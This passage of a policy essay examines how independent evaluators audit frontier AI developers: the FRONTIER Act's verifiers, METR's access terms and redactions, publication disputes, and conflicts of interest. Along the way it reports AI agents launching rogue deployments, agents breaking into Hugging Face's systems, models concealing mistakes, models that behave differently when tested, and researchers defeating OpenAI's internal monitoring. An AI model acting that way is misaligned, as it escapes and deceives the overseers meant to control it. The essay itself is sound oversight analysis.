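- The official could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or check a verifier's findings. This resembles the repeated measurements in the Gujarat experiment.
- A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could escape this by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, and that the developer had failed to make it.

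The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too strong. A verifier could protect itself by recommending every precaution it can think of, and the important warnings might then get lost among the trivial ones. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. A small nonprofit could hardly take the job without some such protection, but the protection also removes one reason to be careful.

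At least every six months, a verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would respond to the recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to state whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy and send the government a summary that included the verifier's opinion. Officials could see the unredacted report and review any redaction they thought excessive.

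The developer wouldn't automatically have to make the corrections, although the Commerce Department's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. The developer could be fined up to $1 million per day for each violation of duties such as giving the verifier access. Refusing access for 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The verifier could trigger a quick halt to a release only by concluding that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would then have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer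 could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

The table leaves out the bill's yearly audits, which resemble those in Illinois.

| | Illinois audit | White House accord | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Audits begin in 2028 | Voluntary | Proposed |
| Assessor's main question | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | Do its internal controls work? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
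| Rule on independence | No financial interest on either side, no pay tied to the result | Not defined | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulators |
| Strongest consequence of a bad finding | Publication and a fine of up to $3 million per violation | Review by a board committee | Government order to suspend the model, if the risk is imminent |

Supporters expect the bill to create an industry of assessors. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes the industry would attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance industry veterans and experts from state AI safety institutes, who would compete on their track records. The idea of licensed private regulators goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. But a track record on catastrophes would develop slowly, because a lenient verifier might look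 as successful as a strict one until something went badly wrong.

The bill's effect also depends on the Secretary of Commerce, who could decline to act when a verifier warns of a dangerous model. Trahan's office says that no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks, and the summary lists the Illinois act as one of the bill's targets. If the Illinois audits ended, some developers would not have to be audited at all. For example, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit under the Illinois act but not under the federal bill.

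## Do outside organizations stay independent in practice?

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to examine unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR has described how this affected its own work, most fully in a May 2026 report on four developers.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning traces, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they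 plausibly could have started a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to find and stop. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

METR first prepared a private report for each developer. Each developer then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four developers had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor changes for accuracy or added information in response to their comments.

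METR had less freedom in some earlier work. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the redactions covered some longer extracts from reasoning traces, details of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that a company review was reasonable for a report METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

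But the terms of the 2026 pilot gave developers considerable power. A developer could leave silently at any point before it approved publication of its information. It could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about itself.

Developers that leave a joint evaluation without public notice can make the whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose six developers join, and the evaluator finds serious gaps in monitoring at three of them. Two of those three leave, so the public report covers four developers, only one of which has serious gaps. A reader would conclude that a quarter of the developers examined had the problem, when the true share was half, even if every sentence in the report was correct.

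This bias is more likely because METR prepared its private reports before developers approved anything for publication, so a developer could apparently find out what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. METR's summary doesn't mention any departures, but readers couldn't expect to learn of a silent one. Drug companies cause a similar bias when they leave unfavourable trials unpublished. Researchers could at least compare published antidepressant trials with those the companies had submitted to regulators, whereas a silent exit would leave no such record.

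A developer's option to leave can influence a report even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who knows that a harsh private report might make the developer leave has a reason to give way on minor points so that the public learns the major ones. This may well be the right decision each time, but the developer's employees will also notice that the evaluator gives way when they object.

METR offered developers the option to leave quietly because its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. Without that option, a developer might have refused to join. The four developers that took part gave METR more direct access to non-public information than outside evaluators had had before, and the public learned something about all four. The public might have learned less from a stricter pilot with one participant.

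METR says the same concern for relationships affected smaller decisions. It contested a redaction only when it had a fairly strong reason. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. As a result, some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

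A careful author would leave out a weak, irrelevant claim anyway, but an evaluator may be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. If it drops every weak criticism but keeps some weak praise, the report will be too favourable even though each cut looks sensible. METR doesn't say that it did this, and an outsider couldn't check without seeing the drafts. Avoiding comparisons has a more obvious drawback, because it protects whichever developer has the worst safeguards.

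METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. It says that the developers had no veto over the text and that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to those conclusions. I think this is credible for the main finding, which was unflattering to the four companies. I am less confident about the details, since METR was willing to trade those away. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

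A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR's record gives this some support. Of the 22 risk assessments it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it marks 19 as partnerships with the companies concerned. Without developers' cooperation, METR would have had to do those assessments with much less information or not at all. But developers need evaluators more than they used to. They promised at the White House in September to work with independent ones, and few organizations have METR's experience.

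### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Reuters cited the following week.

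The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having a developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Developers are right to worry about leaks, and METR takes its own precautions against them. For each evaluation, it creates a separate secret copy of its testing software that only the people working on that evaluation can open (METR, 2026). It also encourages staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel. These precautions, like METR's codenames for unreleased models, work best against accidents. Neither they nor an observer would stop a researcher from remembering a training method and taking a job at a competitor.

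An observer could seriously damage an assessment, because employees may be less frank in front of a colleague who reports to management. An exclusivity rule that covered only individual researchers would still let METR send different people to different developers. If the rule covered whole organizations, an evaluator would depend on a single developer for its inside access and couldn't compare several. METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-November, so it evidently didn't have to accept a rule that covered organizations.

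Anthropic told Reuters that "seeking significant control" didn't accurately describe all of its discussions and work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

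Neither reply quite contradicts the report. Anthropic was speaking of "all" its discussions, so some of them could still fit the description. OpenAI can heavily influence a report through redactions without approving its full text. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but in AI a trade secret may also be the evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a secret training method led a model to hide its mistakes. If the developer removes every description of the method, the evaluator can report only that something in the training may have encouraged concealment. Readers then can't judge whether the evaluator was right, and other developers can't check whether they use the same method.

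By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have changed, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, which lets METR publish without approval. CNA reports that METR can also publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. The talks changed before Reuters published its story, so the story can't have caused the initial change, though the reporters' questions might have helped. Amodei's public promise also made it awkward for Anthropic to insist on a veto.

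Anthropic has an understandable reason to treat new evaluators differently, since inexperienced evaluators are more likely to misunderstand a model or accidentally reveal a secret. But new evaluators must therefore start by writing reports that Anthropic is willing to approve. If Anthropic promotes the evaluators it finds easiest to work with, critical ones may never earn the right to publish without approval. Anthropic could reduce this risk by setting a date when its approval right ends, regardless of what an evaluator writes in its first report.

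OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research shows how much can depend on redactions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

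| Work | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluator can tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the report first | Whether they affected the conclusions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No approval of the report, but silent exit and redactions | Which ones METR considered highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No veto, narrow redactions | Whether METR disagrees with them |
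| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence | How they affect the conclusions |

Evaluators have gained freedom since 2025, but they still can't force a developer to reveal the evidence. In November, for example, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of control and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, to investigate. At the end of that month, METR published a post in its *Updates* about how outsiders should investigate such incidents. It covered the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might need, and how investigators should share their findings.

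OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. According to Reuters, the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the third visit. If they had accepted the original schedule, they would have had to write their report from a less complete record. This shows why an investigator should be able to extend an investigation, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI hid the transcripts, since the records of a long and chaotic incident may be hard to assemble.

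Anthropic offered METR more time for a similar job. In September it announced an eight-week partnership, with a possible extension, in which METR would investigate four incidents of Anthropic models hacking other organizations' systems, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). In both cases, though, the company whose models had caused the harm chose its own investigator.

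OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was left out, stood by their findings, and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided.

Changes to clarity can improve a report, and a company that knows its own systems will also spot mistakes made by an outsider who has had six days with them. But emphasis and tone affect what readers remember. In an invented example, "the company's monitors missed the attack for two days" and "the company's monitors detected the attack on the third day" could describe the same event, but a reader of the first sentence would probably think worse of the company. Reviewers of drug trials measured roughly this kind of difference when they found that sponsored studies' conclusions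 matched their results less often.

The investigators said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They wanted the public to benefit from future investigations, including ones they might not carry out themselves. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a more selfish motive, but could soften a report in the same way.

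Studies of pollution auditors and drug trials couldn't show whether unpaid inspectors who can enter only by invitation report more honestly than paid ones. In the Hugging Face investigation and the Frontier Risk Report, such inspectors said they felt pressure, but neither document shows how much milder that pressure made their reports. Someone could measure this by giving a second team the same evidence and a legal right to publish, then comparing the two reports, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

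METR's later work suggests that the pressure has limits. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. In October METR published the results of another exercise, in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI signed a further agreement with METR in November, so METR evidently hadn't lost its access by publishing criticism. OpenAI may tolerate more criticism than its critics think, or METR may have learned how much OpenAI will tolerate.

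Reuters quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who thinks evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in exchange for their privileged access. If she is right, an evaluator can anticipate what would upset the developer and leave it out, even if nobody there makes a threat.

### People who move between developers and evaluators

Many people who assess developers used to work for one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022, and had also worked at DeepMind, according to Business Standard. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside.

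At least four former OpenAI employees have led outside organizations. Besides Barnes, they are Miles Brundage at AVERI, Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, and Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Kokotajlo also sits on Apollo's board. Holden Karnofsky has moved in the opposite direction. He founded Coefficient Giving, which funds several outside organizations, and now works at Anthropic.

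Five well-known cases don't show how common such moves are, because founders attract far more press coverage than researchers who change jobs. Kahn reported that developers often hire away people with the skills needed for auditing, but gave no count. A count would require evaluators to publish where their staff came from and where they went, with dates. Readers could then compare each move with the assessments that person had worked on.

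Someone who moves from a developer to an outside evaluator may still have friends at the company or own its shares, and so want to think well of it. But someone who left after a disagreement may be too eager to find fault. Former employees also know things that help them ask better questions, such as which internal documents exist and which numbers a team can easily make look good. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would lose this knowledge.

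A move from an evaluator to a developer is more worrying, because the person may have been hoping for the job while writing the assessment. Suppose a researcher leads a favourable review of a developer in March and joins its safety team in June. Readers would reasonably trust the review less, even though the move doesn't prove that she went easy on the company. The developer may have hired her because she did the review well, and she may have thought of applying only after finishing it. The evaluator could answer some of the readers' doubts if it had kept her drafts and a record of any disagreements with colleagues.

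Moore and colleagues want financial auditors never to take jobs with companies they audit. This rule would be severe for AI evaluators, because a researcher who had assessed all the leading developers could never work at any of them. Many good candidates would probably refuse to join. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose seems more realistic. Evaluation organizations could also require staff to report job discussions with a developer as soon as they begin and to stop work on that developer immediately.

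Neither rule would address old friendships. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, repeats the New York Post's claim that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. It also notes that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, and that Barnes, as a student, had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Blaze argues that these connections create opportunities for bias and even corruption.

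The Blaze gives no example of a METR finding that any of these connections influenced. Some of the connections are also rather remote. METR separated from the Alignment Research Center in December 2023, and Coefficient Giving isn't among the donors METR names, though METR says it has many other donors. METR's harshest published review concerned Anthropic, the company The Blaze says METR is too close to. Still, former colleagues may trust each other's word when a stranger would ask for proof. This would be hard to detect in a published report, because readers can't see which questions weren't asked.

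Ties among outside organizations get less attention than ties to developers, but they matter when one organization seems to confirm another's findings. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident together, and METR now lists Greenblatt among its staff. METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI also share several important funders. Agreement between two evaluators about a model is stronger evidence when they have different staff, donors and methods, because people with the same training and friends are more likely to make the same mistake.

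### Rules that evaluators have proposed for themselves

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in a company they evaluate.

A rule on equity is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it covers only part of the problem. An evaluator who owns no shares in Anthropic might still lose money if an alarming report about Anthropic scared investors away from AI companies in general. A ban on all such investments would be hard to follow, since ordinary funds often own shares in big technology companies. Evaluation organizations could instead ban direct holdings in any AI developer or major supplier and allow broad funds. No rule can stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at a developer. Disclosing a conflict can also backfire, as Moore and colleagues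 warned.

In its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. In the approach to transparency it published on 14 October 2026, METR said it wants to be able to disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. That would go further than the Frontier Risk Report, where METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant, but readers would still have to trust METR's judgment about material they can't see.

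METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It wrote in a related proposal that evaluators assessing whether unreleased models behave as intended would ideally have access to a developer's code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying similar questions. The next day Anthropic announced METR's embedded access, and METR promised that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV.

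OpenAI's agreements a month later fell short of these proposals. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, which is hard to reconcile with private interviews. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Some vetting is reasonable, because these people will see valuable secrets. But a developer with this power could reject the researcher it expected to be most critical and cite security. A fairer rule would let the developer reject people only for specific security reasons, and let the evaluator report publicly how many people the developer had rejected.

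Several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, the voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A common standard makes it harder for a developer to avoid a condition by switching evaluators, since an evaluator can point out that its competitors would insist on the same one. But METR helped write AEF-1, so the evaluators are partly setting their own rules. A developer can also still refuse to work with an evaluator that follows the standard.

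Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access to developers, and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation would be especially hard to enforce. If a developer doesn't renew an agreement after a critical report, it can say that its priorities changed or that it found a better evaluator, and either may be true. A fixed-term agreement that the developer couldn't end early would help, but only until it expired.

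The conditions would constrain developers more if evaluators refused work that didn't meet them. Apollo did something like this when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. But refusing can leave a serious danger undiscovered, since even partial access might have uncovered it. A developer may also find a less demanding evaluator. OpenAI found four organizations willing to start in November with less access than Altman had promised.

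The letter also objects to evaluators having other significant business with the developers they assess. This clearly applies to Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic, but it's less clear how it would apply to a company that a developer might want to buy. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is some evidence that its founders care about staying separate from OpenAI. But Goodfire's investors now know what OpenAI might pay, which would give them a reason to want the two companies to stay on good terms.

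## When is independence a good enough reason to found a new organization?

METR was independent of developers before it became a separate organization. After its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, left OpenAI, her team worked as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. According to an early version of METR's website, the team was a small group of employees and contractors that worked largely apart from the rest of ARC. Paul Christiano, ARC's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky advised it. In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a nonprofit called METR. The team had already worked with developers for a while by then, and METR described the move as the end of an incubation period.

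Miles Brundage, who co-founded the auditing institute AVERI, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. His own account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is milder. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the company now reviewed its publications from so many angles that he couldn't publish on everything he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and that the public is right to question policy ideas from people with a financial stake. Industry warnings that AI is improving quickly are often dismissed as hype.

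When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that most people who could work there probably should, and that working outside is more often better for policy research than for safety and security work. He was also open to joining an existing nonprofit instead of starting one. AVERI launched in January 2026, fifteen months after he left.

Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 to continue research that his colleagues no longer found promising. He had joined its safety team in 2023 to study how people and AI systems can oversee AI models together. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that the combination was modestly better than AI alone at identifying vulnerabilities. Jain thought there was much more to discover. His colleagues disagreed, so he left the team and continued the research in his spare time while still at DeepMind, paying for some of the computing power himself. In August 2026,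 the Arizona Daily Star reported on his new nonprofit, Sampura Research, and on his co-founder Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google.

Sampura has raised $6.5 million and has pledges for another $4.2 million. Jain had asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, but the funder encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. Google is far richer than Sampura, but a developer's budget doesn't help researchers whose projects the developer has lost interest in. Jain expects to have more resources for his work at Sampura than he had at Google.

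### Work that readers can't check

Barnes and Brundage wanted people to be able to trust what they published, whereas Jain mainly wanted to choose his subject. Trust matters most for work that readers can't check. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, only a few people could read the agents' transcripts, and everyone else had to rely on the report those people wrote. Readers of an audit also can't check much of the evidence, because it is confidential.

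An auditor also has to consider whether the company has staged the evidence. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software reduced pollution when it detected an emissions test. Readers can't repeat the auditor's search for such tricks, so they have to trust the auditor's honesty and skill.

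By contrast, suppose a researcher at a developer claims that a new training method makes models lie less, and publishes her code and data. Sceptics can train an open-weight model with the method and test the claim themselves. Once several groups have done so, it hardly matters who paid the researcher. Her employer matters more if the method works only on the largest models, because very few people could then afford to repeat the experiment. Her employer also matters if it might have kept the method secret, but she could avoid that by working at a university or an existing nonprofit.

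Readers can check some of a tool's results themselves but have to trust an auditor for others. Sean McGregor, who works at AVERI, created BenchRisk, which assesses the quality of benchmarks. Anyone can look at a public benchmark and decide whether BenchRisk's assessment is fair. Brundage also hopes that auditors will apply BenchRisk to developers' private benchmarks, so that they can vouch for the tests without revealing the company's data. Readers would have to trust the auditor's assessment of those benchmarks because they couldn't see them.

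Sampura's work should be fairly easy to check. It plans to build a "judge" that oversees AI models and asks a person when its AI component is unsure. It will compare the judge with human reviewers and with systems built on models such as GPT and Gemini, and publish the results on a leaderboard. If Sampura releases enough of its tests, others can repeat the comparison. Such outside checks would be useful because Sampura will be ranking its own product, which gives it a stake in the result even without ties to a developer.

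There is still a good argument for doing checkable work outside developers. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* claims that developers prefer research that suits their strengths, such as experiments on large models, and neglect alignment theory and work on small models. It also claims that developers have later adopted some methods that nonprofits and academics explored first. The fund raises money for such researchers, so it isn't neutral, and developers' priorities may have changed since it wrote this. But Jain's experience shows how a line of research can lose support inside a company. This is a reason to have many places to do research, even if everyone trusted developers completely.

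### A worked example

A researcher who suspects that a developer's models hide their mistakes from users could investigate on the developer's internal safety team or at an established outside evaluator. For the public to learn from her work, she has to see the evidence, publish it intact and be believed. The table gives invented probabilities for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

| | Seeing the evidence | Publishing it intact | Being believed | All three |
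|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 |
| Outside | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256 |

She is more likely to inform the public from outside, even though she is less than half as likely to see the evidence. She loses this advantage if her chance of seeing the evidence from outside falls to 0.225, because 0.225 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.144, which equals her chance of informing the public from inside.

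Now suppose she wants to fix the problem by changing how the developer trains its models. Only the developer can do this, so she needs to get access and the developer needs to adopt her fix. If we again invent a probability for each step, her chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 inside the developer and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 outside it, so she is more than five times as likely to succeed from inside.

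Most jobs involve both public findings and fixes. Moving outside raises her chance of success on a public finding by 0.112 and lowers her chance on a fix by 0.37. If a finding and a fix are equally valuable, she should go outside only if public findings make up more than about 77% of her projects.

These results change a lot with the guesses. People are more likely to believe a company that admits a problem than one that reports good news, so the insider's chance of being believed might rise to 0.8 if her finding is alarming. If the developer published alarming findings as readily as other findings, she would do better inside, with 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. If alarming findings had only a 0.2 chance of being published, the result would be 0.144 again.

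The model also omits how much each finding or fix matters, and it counts being believed as a success even when the researcher is wrong. It treats findings and fixes as separate, although a public finding can push a developer to fix something. It also leaves out who would take the job if she didn't. If the developer could easily hire someone just as good but the evaluator's position would stay empty, the model underestimates the value of going outside.

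### Joining an existing evaluator

The outsider's numbers are for an established evaluator. A new one would probably find it harder to get access. If its chance of seeing the evidence were 0.1 in its first year, its chance of informing the public would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. Joining the established evaluator would give the researcher four times that chance, and staying at the developer would also be better than founding. A new evaluator may have to earn readers' trust too, which would lower its chances further.

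Several existing organizations are growing. METR has $71 million in new commitments, and Apollo Research has opened an office in San Francisco and is hiring for many roles. FAR.AI plans technical workshops and other events alongside its research, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Someone who wants to leave a developer can get most of the benefits of independence by joining one of these organizations, and would have colleagues who know how to negotiate access.

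She would need another reason to found a new organization. Perhaps she thinks METR is too reluctant to compare companies, or doesn't want to work for an evaluator that also sells products to developers. If she can't persuade an existing organization to change, a new one might be the only place where she can work on acceptable terms.

It may also be that no existing organization focuses on the work the founder wants to do. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation, and that it would consider doing audits itself if it could hire enough people without neglecting this. It also invited people to help other auditors or governments run tests that METR had designed. AVERI plans pilot audits, but Brundage says they are meant to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". So neither was set up mainly to supply the routine yearly audits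 that Illinois will require from 2028. Kahn reports that Brundage expects established accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do this work. A founder who wants to do audits therefore has a better case for a new organization than one who wants to repeat METR's experiments.

### Joining a state institute

A researcher could also join a state institute such as the UK AI Security Institute. The government funds it, so it can keep studying a question after foundations lose interest. It also works with nonprofits such as METR.

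State institutes have their own problems. A new government may change what its institute studies, or close it. People in other countries may suspect that the institute protects its own country's companies, which would be a serious weakness if several governments had to rely on the same audit. State institutes don't always get good access, as the British institute's short test of Claude Opus 4.6 showed, and developers can usually pay specialists more. No existing state institute quite matches the body Brundage wants for inspecting AI auditors, which would pay better than the government but remain democratically accountable, and could impose fines or withdraw accreditation.

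METR wrote in the same clarification that it expected its role to depend partly on whether governments wanted to work with outsiders or do audits in-house, and on how well governments and other evaluators ran the tests. If the British institute already examines a risk well and publishes its findings freely, a new nonprofit that studies the same risk for the same British readers may add little. A nonprofit has a stronger case where the state keeps its results secret or where readers distrust the government.

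### Hobbhahn's argument for more organizations

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued for more AI safety organizations soon after he started Apollo in 2023. He agreed that it is normally wiser to join an existing organization, where a newcomer can find mentors, but he thought AI safety was an exception because existing organizations rejected too many people who could do useful work. He guessed that there were twice as many capable people as jobs if he counted those who could contribute within about a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who might need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based this partly on Apollo's own applicants and on people he knew other organizations had rejected. He admitted that he had no solid method and that, as a founder, he was biased.

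The argument depends on how fast the field has to grow. Hobbhahn estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage if that number had to grow tenfold every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years would probably require new ones. A field of 300 people would grow to 3,000 in four years at the slower rate and to 30,000 at the faster one.

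Hobbhahn thought funders would lose little even if more than half of the new organizations failed. Many of the organizations' employees would otherwise have had no job in AI safety, and some might have helped tech companies build more capable models. After a failure, they would have more experience and could apply to the organizations that survived.

This is an argument for more places to do safety research, and it has little to do with independence. It would be weaker if developers' internal teams hired all the rejected applicants. But it can justify founding an organization to do work that readers can check, even though independence alone wouldn't be a good enough reason.

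The situation has also changed since 2023, at least for evaluators. METR has plenty of money but has struggled to find people. Barnes says the safety arguments METR has to judge are becoming more complex and depend on details of how a company trained its model. METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work for developers. Hobbhahn's higher estimate mostly concerned people who still needed training, so there can be too many promising beginners and too few experienced evaluators at the same time. If three senior researchers left METR to found a competitor, the public might get two weaker evaluators instead of one good one.

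Others have made the same objection about mentoring. A comment on *AI safety field-building projects I'd like to see* relays one response to the idea of a competitor to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The response was that only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people at the time could do that kind of mentoring. Hobbhahn answers such objections by arguing that people learn to mentor and lead research by doing it, and that many good mentors work at developers, where they have little reason to take on newcomers. This is a reasonable answer for a group that experiments on open-weight models, since its early mistakes will mostly waste its own time. It is less convincing for an auditor, whose early mistakes could reassure the public about a dangerous model.

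*AI safety undervalues founders* claims that the field is also short of people who start organizations, because research jobs often offer better pay, higher status and easier access to offices and advisers. If so, telling every potential founder to take a research job would be a waste. But many of the successful founders it names, including Barnes and Hobbhahn, do a lot of research themselves, which suggests that founders need research skill as well as a willingness to take risks.

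### Duplicated work and crowded developers

Two small evaluators may each spend a year writing nearly the same hacking tests and looking for the same kind of security engineer. Hobbhahn doesn't mind some duplication, and suggests that a new group could spend its first year repeating other people's research to build its skills. Repetition can also reveal mistakes, as it did when engineers repeated the pollution auditors' measurements in Gujarat. But two groups could share tools and still interpret the results separately.

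Developers' limited capacity to host evaluators is harder to get around. A developer has to vet the evaluator's staff, set up their access and answer their questions, often with help from the employees who do its own safety work. This burden could grow as evaluations become more thorough. Apollo Research wrote in October 2026 that outsiders need deep and persistent access to check a developer's claims about scheming. OpenAI began its embedded assessments with four organizations, and METR was the only one to get Anthropic's highest tier of access.

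If a developer will host only four evaluators, a fifth organization can get in only by replacing one of them. This would be an improvement if the newcomer were better, but it would not increase the amount of scrutiny. Developers probably have no fixed limit, and may exaggerate how much trouble evaluators cause. They could also prepare one set of documents for several evaluators. Even so, a founder who plans to study unreleased models should ask developers about access before hiring anyone, and plan for what to do if they refuse.

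### Choosing the mildest evaluator

One argument for having several evaluators is that a developer then can't rely on a single lenient one. This holds only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, or if several evaluators examine the same model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a serious fault and that three evaluators would report it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. If the developer picks the evaluator least likely to report it, the public has a 0.3 chance of learning about the fault. If only the second evaluator existed, that chance would be 0.7. Adding evaluators can therefore make the public less likely to learn about a fault, because the developer has more to choose from.

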